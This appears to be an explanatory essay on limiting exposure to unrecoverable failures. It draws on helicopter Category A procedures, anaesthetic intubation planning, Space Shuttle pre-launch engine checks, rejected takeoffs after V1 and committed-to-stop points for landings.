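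### Taking a shorter path

Offshore crews often cannot choose another site, because the oil platform or ship is where the work is. An engine failure as the helicopter leaves the deck may drop it onto the deck edge, and a slow departure leaves it in the avoid region for longer. CASA recommends a takeoff that deals with both problems:

1. The pilot places the helicopter with its rotor tips at the forward edge of the deck and picks out a visual marker to the side.
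2. From the hover, the pilot raises the power to between 110% and 120% of what hovering requires and climbs straight up without pausing.
3. At a height chosen beforehand, called the rotation point, the pilot pushes the nose forward and crosses the edge.
4. The helicopter accelerates in level flight, or in a very slight descent, to its takeoff safety speed.

Computer modelling of this technique for several European helicopter types gave mean exposure times below nine seconds. Exposure on some takeoffs could still be longer, so an operator with a nine-second limit needs to know how much the times vary for its own helicopter, weather and pilots.

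The power setting is a compromise. Climbing faster helps the helicopter clear the edge if an engine fails at the rotation point. But if the engine fails just before that point, a light helicopter may balloon upwards before the pilot can stop the climb, and may then land hard or leave the pilot without a view of the deck. The best setting within the range depends on the helicopter type. The rotation point is also a compromise, because a lower one brings the helicopter closer to the deck edge and a higher one makes it harder to return to the deck.

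Simulations showed that a one-second delay by the pilot can reduce clearance from the deck edge by up to 15 ft, which is all the clearance that Category A procedures provide. A 10-knot headwind adds only about 5 ft.

Manufacturers can do some of this work for the operator. *Performance class 2 with defined limited exposure for offshore operation* (Thomas and Voinchet, 2019) describes procedures that Airbus designed for this purpose. Each combines a short, simple takeoff or landing with a given weight, so that Airbus can calculate the exposure time and the resulting risk. Airbus kept the manoeuvres for its twin-engine H145 close to those for flights with full protection against an engine failure, to standardise what crews do. CASA recommends using such procedures wherever practical.

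#### Climbing out of a clearing

In a clearing, the pilot has to climb above the trees before accelerating, and the climb uses most of the exposure time. In a CASA example, the operator limits exposure to 18 seconds, and the helicopter needs about 5 seconds of level flight to reach its takeoff safety speed. That leaves 13 seconds for the vertical climb, enough to gain 65 ft at 300 ft per minute (5 ft per second).

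Exposure in such a takeoff starts on entering the avoid region. If that happens at 15 ft, the pilot can start to accelerate at about 80 ft above the ground. The same sum gives quite different answers for other limits and rates of climb:

| Exposure limit | Time left for the climb | Height gained at 300 ft/min | Height gained at 600 ft/min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 s | 4 s | 20 ft | 40 ft |
| 18 s | 13 s | 65 ft | 130 ft |
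| 36 s | 31 s | 155 ft | 310 ft |

With a nine-second limit, even the faster climb clears little more than a row of bushes and a house, so CASA doubts that vertical takeoffs from confined areas will be possible under that limit. In the last case, the 300 ft height limit would end the climb before the time ran out.

The acceleration takes 5 seconds whatever the height of the trees. An operator who cuts it to 3 seconds can climb another 10 ft at the slower rate. CASA advises changing to forward flight as soon as the helicopter can clear every obstacle by an adequate margin with both engines running, because climbing higher only adds exposure.

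Some clearings allow a better departure than a vertical climb. From a football field with trees at the far end, the pilot can stay low and gain speed over the grass, outside the avoid region and with room to land, then climb steeply over the trees. Exposure starts only when the pilot judges that there is no longer room to stop, and the helicopter reaches the trees with more of the speed it needs than it would have in a vertical climb.

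If the clearing is too small for that and has good visual references to the side, CASA sees advantages in climbing straight up. Many pilots climb backwards instead to keep the pad in view. A vertical climb needs fewer control inputs, allows faster acceleration afterwards and is less likely to make the tail hit something behind it.

#### Landing without exposure

A steady approach can avoid exposure that a more complicated one would create. If a helicopter above the Category A weights approaches a ground-level pad at a normal, constant angle, CASA counts no exposure, even though the helicopter may pass through the avoid region of its published diagram. The helicopter needs little power in the descent and has enough in reserve to hover, so CASA expects it to reach the pad after an engine failure.

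High trees may force the pilot to approach in two stages, first at a normal angle to a hover above the clearing and then straight down. The exposure begins as the helicopter slows below its takeoff safety speed and lasts until touchdown. In that time, the pilot must stop, find visual markers for the hover and descend. CASA warns that this may take longer than the limit allows, in which case a heavy helicopter cannot use the site.

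### Lengthening the time a failure can be survived

Before many operations, the anaesthetist gives drugs that make the patient unconscious and paralysed, then passes a breathing tube into the windpipe (*intubation*). The drugs stop the patient's breathing before anyone has confirmed that the tube will go in. The exposure lasts until the team can deliver oxygen by some route, and until then the patient has only the oxygen already in the lungs and blood.

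Usually the team can place the breathing tube or deliver oxygen another way. *When Our “Best” Isn’t Good Enough*, a case report, cites an estimate that teams can neither intubate nor ventilate in 0.0019% to 0.04% of cases (about 1 in 53,000 to 1 in 2,500). Even at the higher rate, a department can go years without a case.

#### What preoxygenation buys

Before giving the drugs, the anaesthetist has the patient breathe oxygen through a close-fitting mask. This *preoxygenation* washes nitrogen out of the lungs and fills the space with oxygen. A rough upper limit on how long the supply lasts is:

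time = volume of gas in the lungs × fraction that is oxygen ÷ oxygen used per minute

Suppose an adult patient's lungs hold 2.5 litres after a normal breath out and the body uses 0.25 litres of oxygen a minute. If the patient has been breathing air, about 14% of the gas in the lungs is oxygen, so the supply lasts 1.4 minutes. If preoxygenation raises that to 90%, it lasts 9 minutes. The safe time is shorter in both cases, because the patient is in danger before the oxygen runs out.

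The patients who most need the extra time may get the least. Someone whose lungs hold only 1.25 litres when lying flat, and who uses 0.3 litres of oxygen a minute, has less than 4 minutes even after the same preoxygenation. Raising the head of the bed can help because the abdomen then presses less on the lungs, leaving more room for oxygen.

Illness can shorten the time further. In *Tracheal Intubation in the Critically Ill*, Myatra reports that critically ill adults have more complications from intubation than patients in operating rooms, and a higher death rate over the following 28 days. Their illnesses must account for some of those deaths, but Myatra also points to the effect of illness on the body's reserves and to the varied experience of the people who intubate these patients.

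The latest British recommendations, the *Difficult Airway Society 2025 guidelines for management of unanticipated difficult tracheal intubation* (2025), extend the idea beyond the first few minutes. They draw on 1,241 papers and three rounds of expert voting, and give priority to delivering oxygen continuously throughout the procedure ("peroxygenation"). Preoxygenation gives the patient a fixed store of oxygen that runs down, and giving more between attempts, or through the nose during them, may restore some of it.

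#### Rapid-sequence induction

Patients with a full stomach face a second danger, because the stomach's contents may come up and enter the lungs once the drugs have suppressed the reflexes that protect the airway. In a *rapid-sequence induction*, the anaesthetist gives the sedative and a fast-acting paralysing drug in quick succession so that the tube can seal off the windpipe as soon as possible.

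This shortens the exposure to one failure but can worsen another. In the traditional method, the team does not pump oxygen into the lungs while waiting for the paralysis, because some of the gas could inflate the stomach. The patient must rely on stored oxygen during the wait, so the method depends on good preoxygenation. A planning checklist from the Difficult Airway Society (2025) prompts the team to consider, before starting, the risk from stomach contents and whether they can carry out their preoxygenation plan.

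#### Whether waking the patient is a real fallback

If the tube will not go in, the obvious fallback is to let the patient wake up and breathe, but this works only if the patient starts breathing before the oxygen runs out. If the drugs take 6 minutes to wear off, the first patient in the example, with 9 minutes of oxygen, might wake in time, but the second, with less than 4, would not. If the team can keep delivering oxygen, both patients can wait until the drugs wear off.

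The guidelines set out four steps. Plan A is intubation. Plan B is a supraglottic airway, a device that sits above the voice box rather than passing through it. Plan C is a face mask, and Plan D is an emergency front-of-neck airway, for which the anaesthetist cuts into the windpipe through the front of the neck. Guidelines in other countries use a similar staged response, according to *Airway Management in the ICU and Emergency Department in Resource-Limited Settings*.

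A team drill from the Difficult Airway Society (2026) shows when a team would wake the patient. It starts with a routine operation at 7 pm, when the senior anaesthetist is at home. The team may try to intubate three times, plus one more, and then has to move on to Plan B, a supraglottic airway. If that works and oxygen is reaching the lungs, the team stops to think, and its default is to wake the patient. It can also go ahead with surgery if it is essential, intubate through the device or make an airway in the neck.

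If Plans B and C both fail, waking the patient is no longer an option in the drill. The team keeps the patient asleep and fully paralysed and goes straight to Plan D. The team can therefore fall back on waking the patient when intubation fails, but not when they cannot deliver oxygen, which is when the patient most urgently needs a fallback.

The team can also shorten the last step by preparing for it early. In the drill, an assistant opens the front-of-neck kit as soon as the supraglottic airway has failed, while the anaesthetist is still trying the face mask. This wastes a sterile pack if the mask works, but it saves the team from having to look for a scalpel while the patient's oxygen runs down if the mask fails.

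The boundary is less sharp in practice. *Unexpected difficult airway management and usefulness of high-flow nasal oxygenation* (Arai, Osawa and Asai, 2026) describes a 44-year-old woman whose airway had looked normal. Repeated attempts to intubate her failed, and ventilating her became difficult with both the face mask and the supraglottic airway. The team woke her and cancelled the operation. Waking a patient can therefore succeed even when ventilation is getting worse, though one successful case cannot show how often it does.

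A week later, the team removed the avoid region. They intubated the same woman while she was awake and breathing for herself, guiding the tube with a flexible camera and giving her a high flow of oxygen through the nose. Her oxygen level did not fall, and if they had failed to place the tube, they could have withdrawn it and left her breathing.

Awake intubation has limits too. *When Our "Best" Isn't Good Enough* describes a patient for whom it failed at one hospital, so the next team had to intubate with the patient asleep and paralysed. Awake intubation is also uncomfortable and takes time, so it is hard to justify for every patient when the dangerous failure is so rare.

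### Testing before commitment

The Space Shuttle lifted off using three liquid-fuel main engines, which could be shut down, and two solid rocket boosters, which could not be shut down once they were burning. The boosters supplied 71% of the thrust needed to lift off. "There is no recall," a launch team manager told Smithsonian magazine's *5…4…3…2…Abort*.

NASA therefore lit the main engines first. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, they started one after another, 0.12 seconds apart, beginning 6.6 seconds before liftoff, and ran up to full thrust while bolts still held the Shuttle to the pad. A computer on each engine checked about 30 measurements, such as temperature, pressure and fuel flow, 50 times a second. All three engines had to reach 90% of full thrust by three seconds before liftoff, and every measurement had to be within limits when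 the countdown reached zero.

The onboard computers lit the boosters and released the bolts only after that. Lighting a booster took three simultaneous electrical signals, one to arm the system and two to fire it, according to *SRB Ignition*, a NASA reference page. A single stray signal therefore could not commit the Shuttle to flight.

The check stopped five launches after at least one main engine had started, as NASA's *STS-41D and the First Space Shuttle Launch Pad Abort* recounts:

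| Date and Shuttle | When the computers stopped the launch | Cause | Days until launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June 1984, Discovery | 4 s before liftoff | one engine did not light | 65 |
| 12 July 1985, Challenger | 3 s before liftoff | faulty sensor suggested a slow coolant valve | 17 |
| 22 March 1993, Columbia | 3 s after the engines started | rubber fragment made a valve leak | 35 |
| 12 August 1993, Discovery | 3 s after the engines started | faulty fuel-flow sensor | 31 |
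| 18 August 1994, Endeavour | 1.9 s before liftoff | overheating in an oxidiser pump | 43 |

The Shuttle flew 135 times, and its computers stopped five other launches after the main engines had started, or about one in 28. Bad sensors caused two of the five stops. A false alarm on the pad delayed the launch by a few weeks and required some engine work, which NASA could accept because the alternative was flying with an engine that might be failing. The same false alarm would be far more dangerous to an airliner close to V1.

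Engines that passed the test could still fail during the climb. Seventeen days after the 1985 abort, Challenger's engines passed, but one shut down on the way up. The Shuttle already had enough speed and height to continue on two engines, a fallback it might not have had if the engine had failed earlier. It reached a slightly lower orbit than planned, and the crew met most of the mission's scientific goals.

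The check also could not cover the boosters, because lighting one committed the Shuttle to launch. In January 1986, Challenger's main engines passed the check again and the Shuttle lifted off. A seal in one booster failed, and the Shuttle broke up just over a minute into the flight, killing all seven people on board. A planner who relies on a last-minute test needs to list which failures it can detect and look for earlier evidence about the rest.

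#### Stopping safely after the test

In June 1984, a cancelled launch left the crew aboard a fully fuelled Shuttle, and hydrogen caught fire near the engines after they shut down. Hydrogen flames are invisible, and the astronauts would have run through them if they had left at once. NASA later programmed the computers to start the water sprays automatically and fitted steel plates beneath the walkway to shield anyone crossing it.

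The 1994 abort came so late that a backup computer began counting as if the Shuttle had taken off. If it had kept running, it might have fired the booster separation bolts 1 minute and 40 seconds later. The rest of the Shuttle, which the boosters held up on the pad, would then have fallen over. The crew's duties after an abort therefore included shutting down the backup flight software.

Turning off the engines did not by itself make the Shuttle acceptably safe, so NASA had to plan and practise what came next. After a shutdown, the launch team needed about 10 minutes for the critical safety steps and about 45 minutes to secure everything and get the crew out. Smithsonian magazine reports that the final rehearsal before each flight always ended in an abort after the engines had started.

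#### Tests that miss the problem

Anaesthetists also examine patients before giving the drugs, but the examination is a weaker test than running an engine. Kitsiripant, Jitpakdee and colleagues (2026), in *Mismatch Between Preoperative Airway Assessment and Unanticipated Difficult Tracheal Intubation*, studied cases of unexpectedly difficult intubation. Most patients had shown no obvious high-risk signs at the routine assessment. The difficulty appeared only after the patient was asleep, when the anaesthetist looked into the throat with a laryngoscope.

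That result is partly due to how the researchers chose the cases, since a patient with obvious signs would be less likely to count as unexpected. It still shows that a normal assessment is not enough reason to start without a plan for failure, though it does not show how many difficult patients the assessment catches.

A closer equivalent to the Shuttle's engine check is to look at the airway while the patient is still awake. The Difficult Airway Society suggests considering this in its planning checklist, using a thin camera through the nose or a video laryngoscope. The anaesthetist can then see some of the relevant anatomy and still decide not to give the drugs. The view may change once the muscles relax, so even this test is incomplete.

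### When a shorter exposure is more dangerous

A crew that focuses only on reducing the time spent without a fallback may take on other risks. On an approach, a pilot can postpone exposure by keeping up speed until the last moment, then stopping abruptly over the pad. CASA advises against this because the pilot may mishandle the manoeuvre, land hard, overshoot the pad or strike the ground with the tail. A pilot who arrives fast may also lose sight of the landing site. All of these can happen with both engines working, whereas engine failures are very rare.

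The same applies to the helideck takeoff. If it is too energetic, the pilot quickly loses visual references and may become disoriented when trying to return to the deck, especially at night. The helicopter would reach takeoff safety speed sooner by accelerating in a steep descent, but the remaining engine might be unable to stop the descent before the helicopter hit something. CASA tells pilots not to sacrifice the caution that a particular deck requires, such as one on a moving ship, just to stay within the exposure limit.

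In anaesthesia, rushing can eliminate the remaining fallbacks. *When Our “Best” Isn’t Good Enough* notes that repeated attempts at intubation can cause swelling and bleeding, which make the airway harder to manage. Trying again is tempting because each attempt might end the emergency at once. The limit of three attempts plus one gives the rest of the team a reason to interrupt, and in the drill they rehearse what they would say to an anaesthetist who wanted to carry on.

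Sometimes the longer exposure is the better choice even if everyone performs well. From some confined pads, a helicopter pilot can reach the takeoff safety speed sooner by leaving at an angle than by climbing straight up. But if an engine fails early in the angled departure, the helicopter may come down outside the pad, among people or buildings, whereas from a vertical climb it would fall back towards the pad.

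The comparison depends on the harm as well as the time. If an engine is equally likely to fail in any second, the expected harm from each path is proportional to:

exposure time × harm if the engine fails during it

If the angled departure takes 10 seconds and the vertical one 16, the vertical climb is safer when a failure during the angled departure would do, on average, more than 1.6 times as much harm as one during the climb. A car park full of people beside the pad could easily raise that ratio above 1.6. CASA therefore considers it prudent to accept the longer exposure of a vertical takeoff, within the approved limit, where a failed angled departure could kill people on board or on the ground.

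## Deciding at the point of no return

When something goes wrong near V1, the crew has a second or two to work out what it is and act, and the aircraft gains 3 to 6 knots in each of those seconds. The crew also has little experience of rejecting takeoffs. Crews reject an estimated one takeoff in 1,800, according to *Rejecting a Takeoff After V1…Why Does It (Still) Happen?* (Van Es, 2010), a study for the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR. At that rate, a long-haul pilot rejects one about once in 25 years, and a regional jet pilot about once in four years. Almost 90% of these stops begin below 100 knots, so a stop from a higher speed happens only about once in 18,000 takeoffs.

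### Settling the decision on the ground

Airlines leave pilots as little as possible to judge during the takeoff roll. They divide the roll into phases and accept fewer reasons to stop as the aircraft speeds up.

| Phase | What justifies stopping |
|---|---|
| Up to about 80 or 100 knots | any failure or warning the crew notices |
| From there to V1 | an engine failure, or anything that affects safe handling |
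| After V1 | only an aircraft that is unsafe or unable to fly |

A needless stop causes little more than a delay at 50 knots but is dangerous near V1. In *Rejected takeoff after the takeoff decision speed 'V1'*, the Dutch Safety Board cites older American figures showing that only about 2% of rejected takeoffs began above 120 knots, but more than half of the resulting runway overruns and excursions followed stops that began above V1.

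Designers also keep minor faults from distracting the crew. Most modern airliners suppress less important alerts from about 80 knots until the aircraft is 1,500 ft up, so the crew can treat any warning that appears as serious. Suppression can't hide a bang or a violent vibration.

When the aircraft reaches V1, the pilot who is not flying or an automatic voice calls it out. The captain keeps a hand on the thrust levers until the call, then removes it. *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2019), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), quotes the manual of the American charter airline Ameristar, under which a crew that has not begun braking by V1 has chosen by default to continue. A crew that is still unsure at V1 therefore continues the takeoff and does not need to reach agreement first.

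Many airlines also let only the captain order and carry out a stop, even when the first officer is flying. This prevents one pilot from braking while the other tries to take off. But it takes time for a first officer who feels something wrong to tell the captain, and for the captain to understand the problem and take over.

### Crews that stopped after V1

Van Es collected 135 accidents and serious incidents from 1980 to 2008 in which crews began to stop after V1. All involved jets or turboprops of at least 5,500 kg in commercial use. In 90% of the cases the aircraft did not stop on the runway.

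He divided them at 1993, when the FAA and the industry released the *Takeoff Safety Training Aid*. This training material, prompted by earlier accidents, taught pilots to decide by V1 and to continue the takeoff after it. *500 Meters to Spare* (Lacagnina, 2011) gives the number of later cases and the two accident rates.

| | 1980–1993 | 1994–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 63 | 72 |
| Cases per 10 million takeoffs | 1.9 | 1.4 |
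| Stop judged wrong in hindsight | 51% | 44% |
| Stop judged right | 33% | 32% |
| Not enough information to judge | 16% | 24% |
| Stops for reasons other than the engines | 77% | 82% |

The number of wrong decisions stayed at 32. Their share fell from 51% to 44%, mainly because the number of cases that nobody could judge rose from 10 to 17. Without those cases, the share fell only from 60% to 58%.

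The accident rate fell by about a quarter. (The Dutch Safety Board cites van Es's study as showing no change in the rate of high-speed stops, which does not match the study's own figures.) Van Es does not attribute the fall in accidents to the training, because engines and tyres became more reliable over the same years, maintenance may have improved, and more aircraft suppressed minor alerts. Large American airlines adopted the training within a few years, but other operators took up only parts of it, and some turboprop operators may never have used it. A brief survey of European airline pilots suggested that many no longer knew of it.

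Some of the difference may also be due to chance. With so few cases, a difference this large would appear in about one comparison in ten even if the underlying rate had stayed the same.

Engine trouble accounted for only 18% of the later stops. Problems with the aircraft's configuration, such as wrong flap settings or a wrong weight, accounted for 26%, and wheels and tyres for 13%. Van Es suggests that engine failures are easier to judge because the crew can check the instruments and apply a simple rule. Crews have no gauge for a strange vibration, and they seldom encounter one in simulator sessions.

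However, a clear rule does not guarantee the right decision. Engine failures or warnings were still the most common reason crews stopped takeoffs they should have continued, accounting for 50% of these cases in the earlier period and 31% in the later one.

Two events at Frankfurt show how a manageable failure can seem much worse. In March 1993 the captain of a Boeing 747 saw a pair of buzzards over the runway, then heard a bang and felt the aircraft swing left. He believed the birds had damaged two engines, but only one engine had taken in a bird. He stopped from 177 knots and steered onto soft ground to avoid the landing-guidance equipment beyond the runway. In the other event, a burst tyre shook the aircraft so hard that the captain concluded it could not fly. He managed to stop on the runway and later said he had never felt such vibration in an aircraft.

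According to Lacagnina, the Flight Safety Foundation found that pilots had tried to stop from above V1 in 45% of 113 takeoff accidents in which aircraft left the runway between 1995 and early 2008. The Foundation thought that many pilots might be predisposed to stop, and that they overestimated how often something prevents an aircraft from flying.

### What accident records leave out

The 90% figure probably overstates how often a stop after V1 ends off the runway, because overruns usually enter the records, while a stop on a long runway with nothing worse than hot brakes may not. The records van Es used also leave out every crew that felt the same bang or vibration, continued the takeoff and landed safely.

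In a second study, *A Study of Runway Excursions from a European Perspective* (2010), van Es explains how to measure whether a factor is associated with more risk. It requires data on uneventful flights:

risk ratio = (accidents with the factor ÷ normal flights with it) ÷ (accidents without it ÷ normal flights without it)

To see why the uneventful flights matter, suppose 1,000 crews feel a severe vibration just after V1, and the records show that ten crews stopped and overran the runway, while one continued and crashed.

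| | Crews that stopped | Overran | Crews that continued | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 50 | 10 (20%) | 950 | 1 (0.1%) |
| Second case | 990 | 10 (1%) | 10 | 1 (10%) |

Both cases produce the same eleven accidents, but continuing is far safer in the first and far more dangerous in the second. Real crews probably resemble the first case more closely, though van Es's 135 cases cannot establish that. The argument for continuing after V1 rests mainly on the measured stopping and takeoff distances. The accidents add evidence that crews break the rule, and of what they were facing when they did.

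Hindsight also affects the verdicts. Van Es points out that most of the pilots whose decisions he counts as wrong believed at the time that they were right.

### How long the decision takes

The calculation of V1 allows the crew about a second to recognise an engine failure. BCA's *Rejected Takeoff Authority* (2019), a trade magazine article, gives a figure of 1 to 1.25 seconds for the manufacturer Gulfstream. Experiments suggest that many pilots need longer.

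In 1970 the Australian airline Qantas tested pilots in a simulator without telling them that an engine would fail just before V1. Van Es reports that in 86% of cases somebody called out the problem within two seconds. Pilots were slower to act on the call, with only 65% doing so within two seconds and 17% taking more than four. The surprise makes this a realistic test, but it is more than 50 years old and van Es does not say how many pilots took part. The two times can't be added together, since the crews that were slow to call may not have been the ones that were slow to act.

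Harris and Khan, in *Response time to reject a takeoff*, timed 16 professional pilots in a simulator at a range of speeds. The pilots responded faster as the speed rose, until just before V1, when their response times increased sharply. Perhaps they paused to check whether they had passed V1. Van Es says the simulator was simple and timing started when someone called for the stop. The times therefore leave out noticing and diagnosing the fault, which may be the hardest part.

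Boeing ran a larger experiment, reported in *A Study of Decision Making and Performance in Rejected Takeoffs* (Roberson and Shontz, 1992). In a 737 simulator, 24 Boeing instructors and 24 airline pilots faced eight situations near V1, in varied order so that practice would not distort the comparison. Crews had the least runway to spare when the first officer both called and carried out the stop. Boeing therefore recommended that the captain do both, and many airlines adopted the rule.

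Van Es considers that evidence thin. The first officer called and performed the stop in only six trials, and an experienced Boeing captain played that role. An airline later repeated the tests with many of its own crews, including real first officers, and the results gave Boeing more confidence in the rule.

Real emergencies show similar delays. Van Es lists five accidents in which investigators could time the crew:

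| Accident | From recognising the problem to calling it | From the call to acting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 s | 1.5 s | 4.0 s |
| 2 | 2.0 s | 1.0 s | 3.0 s |
| 3 | 1.0 s | 3.0 s | 4.0 s |
| 4 | 0.5 s | 0.3 s | 0.8 s |
| 5 | 1.3 s | 0.8 s | 2.1 s |

These examples may not be typical. Terrence, Gilson and Hancock (2003), in *Assessment of Real Data and Theoretical Issues in Extreme Aviation Environments*, found a much wider range, from 1 to 41 seconds, in 14 cockpit recordings. The emergencies were not limited to takeoff, and all ended in accidents, so the upper figure is weak evidence about a crew watching for trouble near V1.

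An aircraft gains 9 to 18 knots during three seconds of assessment on the takeoff roll. A crew that notices a problem 10 knots below V1 and takes that long to assess it might start braking as much as 8 knots above V1. In 11% of van Es's later cases, the crew decided before V1 to stop but did not begin stopping until after it.

This evidence is ageing, but the 2019 BCA article still cited van Es's study on how long a decision takes. Van Es proposed that airlines could gather more evidence by introducing unannounced failures, including burst tyres, into pilots' regular simulator sessions and recording how long each crew takes to decide.

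### When the aircraft cannot fly

The rule for the last phase has an exception for an aircraft that is "unsafe or unable to fly". Two takeoffs show how hard the exception is to apply.

On 4 June 2010 a Ryanair Boeing 737 was taking off from Eindhoven in the Netherlands with the first officer flying. The aircraft strayed from the centreline early in the roll, and both pilots suspected an engine problem, but the captain found the engine readings normal. Near V1, an arrow on the first officer's display showed a predicted loss of speed, while the captain's showed a large predicted gain. Neither pilot mentioned it. The captain called V1 and took his hand off the thrust levers. The first officer then felt the control column move back by itself and the nose begin to rise. He believed the aircraft was unsafe and closed the thrust levers.

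The Dutch Safety Board found no fault in the aircraft that explained this. The flight recorder showed no movement of the column around V1 but did show strong sideways jolts as the nose came up. The Board thought a disturbance in the air was the likely cause but could not identify one.

On 8 March 2017, an Ameristar MD-83 with 116 people on board at Ypsilanti, Michigan, really was unable to fly. It had been parked for two days near a large hangar, where turbulent gusts jammed the right elevator, one of the tail surfaces that raise the nose. The strongest gust recorded at the airport was 55 knots, below the 65 knots that would have required an inspection. The crew could not detect the jam in their control check because the control column on this type moves only small tabs on the elevators, and the tabs worked normally.

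Five seconds after V1, the captain heard the call to rotate and pulled back, then pulled harder. The nose did not rise, and seven seconds after the rotate call he called for the stop.

| | Eindhoven | Ypsilanti |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 140 knots | 139 knots |
| Speed when the stop began | 152 knots | 173 knots |
| Reason for thinking the aircraft could not fly | jolts, odd speed predictions and a feeling that the nose was rising by itself | no response to seven seconds of pulling back |
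| Who began the stop | the first officer, whom company rules did not authorise to do so | the captain |
| Result | stopped 500 m before the end of a 3,000 m runway, with hot brakes | left the paved surface at 100 knots, with one minor injury |

The first officer at Eindhoven got the better result, but he stopped an aircraft whose nose was already rising. He avoided the usual consequences because the runway was long. The Board calls stopping above V1, especially with the nosewheel off the ground, "in principle" improper and unsafe. When its investigators tried the manoeuvre in a simulator, the aircraft once left the ground briefly, which disarmed the automatic braking and made stopping very difficult.

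The NTSB concluded that the captain at Ypsilanti decided quickly and correctly. To stop on the paved surface, he would have had to brake four seconds sooner, when he had been pulling back for only three seconds. The nose had taken about that long to begin to respond on the aircraft's previous takeoff, so at the last moment when he could still have stopped in time, a working aircraft would have behaved in much the same way.

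Delaying rotation because of the gusts had made the problem worse. The crew had calculated a rotation speed of 142 knots, but the call to rotate came at about 151. At the aircraft's rate of acceleration, pulling back at 142 knots would have revealed the fault about three and a half seconds earlier, close to the four seconds they needed. The NTSB still considered the delay appropriate for the weather, and the crew had no reason to suspect the elevator.

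#### Who may stop

Each takeoff also tested the rule that one person decides whether to stop. At Eindhoven, the pilot who felt the problem was not the one authorised to stop. The Board notes that this is likely in any control problem, because the pilot flying feels it first. Under a strict captain-only rule, the first officer would have had a second or two to describe a confusing sensation and hand over the aircraft.

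At Ypsilanti the captain was training on the MD-83, and the instructor beside him was legally in command. The instructor objected to stopping above V1 and began to reach for the controls, then saw that the captain had already closed the throttles and helped him brake. According to the NTSB, the instructor's restraint, the captain's decision and the clear ground beyond the runway all helped everyone survive. Once one pilot has begun to stop the aircraft, reversing that decision would use up more runway and leave the aircraft slower for another attempt to take off.

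#### How much evidence a stop needs

The Dutch Safety Board distinguishes two kinds of instruction. "If a fire warning appears below 80 knots, stop" links a sign to an action, so a pilot can apply it almost at once. "Stop if the aircraft is unsafe to fly" requires the pilot to interpret the situation first, and the airline's handbook did not define "unsafe to fly".

The Board asked Boeing to define "unsafe to fly" and "unable to fly". Boeing called an aircraft unsafe to fly when stopping carries significantly less risk than flying it, and unable to fly when there is a reasonable probability that the crew could not control it in the air. Neither definition gives a pilot a specific sign to look for. Specific circumstances were not listed because crews might misunderstand the list and make wrong decisions. Van Es would prefer to turn as many of these situations as possible into if-then rules.

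A rough calculation suggests how sure a captain should be that the aircraft cannot fly before choosing to stop. Van Es's second study reports that about 3% of the people on board die in a typical runway excursion, compared with about 20% in other accidents. If stopping always led to an excursion, and continuing in an aircraft that could not fly led to an average accident of another kind, stopping would be safer once the chance that the aircraft could not fly exceeded 3 ÷ 20, or 15%. If continuing in such an aircraft would kill everyone, the threshold would fall to 3%. Either threshold would be higher if a high-speed overrun is deadlier than the average excursion, as seems likely.

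If the Flight Safety Foundation is right about how rarely anything prevents flight, a bang or a vibration alone should fall well below these thresholds. Seven seconds without any response to the controls is far above them. A useful if-then rule could therefore be to stop if the nose does not respond to a firm, sustained pull, but a crew can apply it only after using most of the runway.

For this failure, an earlier check helps more than a better rule for the last few seconds. After the accident, Boeing began designing an extra stop to prevent the elevator from jamming and a new inspection with a lower wind-speed threshold. For the related Boeing 717, it added a taxi check in which the crew watches the elevators move on a cockpit display.

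The exception is rare, but it has happened more than once. An aircraft of the same family rejected a takeoff at Munich in 1999 with a jammed elevator after being parked in gusts of up to 70 knots. The NTSB has since investigated another accident in the DC-9 and MD-80 family, in which the aircraft had been parked outside through two storms with gusts of no more than 46 knots.

Wind can also confuse the decision without damaging the aircraft. AeroInside's *Jet2 B738 at East Midlands on Feb 9th 2020* (2020) reports that a Boeing 737 lost 13 knots of airspeed near V1 in very gusty conditions, and that its crew rejected the takeoff above V1. A sudden drop like this can bring the airspeed reading back below V1, but the aircraft's ground speed hasn't changed and it has no extra runway to stop in.

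### Committing to a landing

A pilot who is landing must at some point give up the option of flying away. Category A helicopter procedures set this *landing decision point* so that the pilot can respond safely to an engine failure at any stage of the landing. If an engine fails before that point, the pilot can abandon the landing and fly away on the remaining engine, and from that point on, the pilot can land safely on one engine.

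CASA describes a weaker version, the *defined point before landing*. If an engine fails after this point, the helicopter may have to make a forced landing, so the crew is exposed wherever the ground is unsuitable for one.

The commitment applies to a helicopter that has lost an engine. With both engines running, a pilot past the decision point can usually still climb away if, for example, a vehicle drives onto the pad. But if an engine then fails early in the climb, the pilot may be unable to keep flying or to return to the pad. A late change of mind can therefore create an avoid region that was not in the original plan.

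Aeroplane crews have often had no defined point after touchdown beyond which they must stop. On 31 July 2008, a Hawker 800A business jet landed on a 5,500 ft runway at Owatonna, Minnesota. More than 17 seconds after touchdown, the captain tried to take off again (Trautvetter, 2017, *FAA Recommends Committed-to-stop Point for Landings*). The aircraft crashed, killing all eight people on board. The NTSB cited the captain's late decision as the probable cause. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the NTSB also found contributing factors, including poor coordination between the pilots and probable fatigue.

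A hypothetical example, not a reconstruction of the accident, shows how the option to go around disappears. Suppose an aircraft touches down at 60 m/s, 300 m along a runway of the same length (1,676 m), and the surface is so slippery that it slows at only 1.2 m/s². To go around, the pilot must wait 3 seconds at constant speed for the engines to reach full power, then accelerate at 2.5 m/s² back to 60 m/s.

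| Go-around begins after | Speed at that moment | Runway left on regaining 60 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 54 m/s | 792 m |
| 10 s | 48 m/s | 433 m |
| 15 s | 42 m/s | 118 m |
| 17 s | 39.6 m/s | 4 m |

A crew that keeps braking also overruns, but leaves the runway at about 17 m/s (62 km/h). If it instead goes around after 17 seconds, it reaches the end at about 60 m/s, with no height and about twelve times the kinetic energy. Crews are more tempted to go around as the end of the runway approaches and the braking looks inadequate, which is when a go-around is least likely to work.

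The NTSB similarly concluded in its *Aviation Accident Report* on Owatonna that accepting an overrun would probably have prevented the accident or made it less severe, because the aircraft would have stopped within the safety area beyond the runway. In a recommendation reproduced in Thomasnet's *NTSB Safety Recommendations Aim to Improve Airplane Safety*, it asked the FAA to make manufacturers of turbine-powered aircraft specify a committed-to-stop point in their flight manuals, after which the crew should not attempt a go-around. For the Hawker, the NTSB suggested the moment when the pilot deploys lift dump, a setting that destroys the wings' lift so that the wheels grip better.

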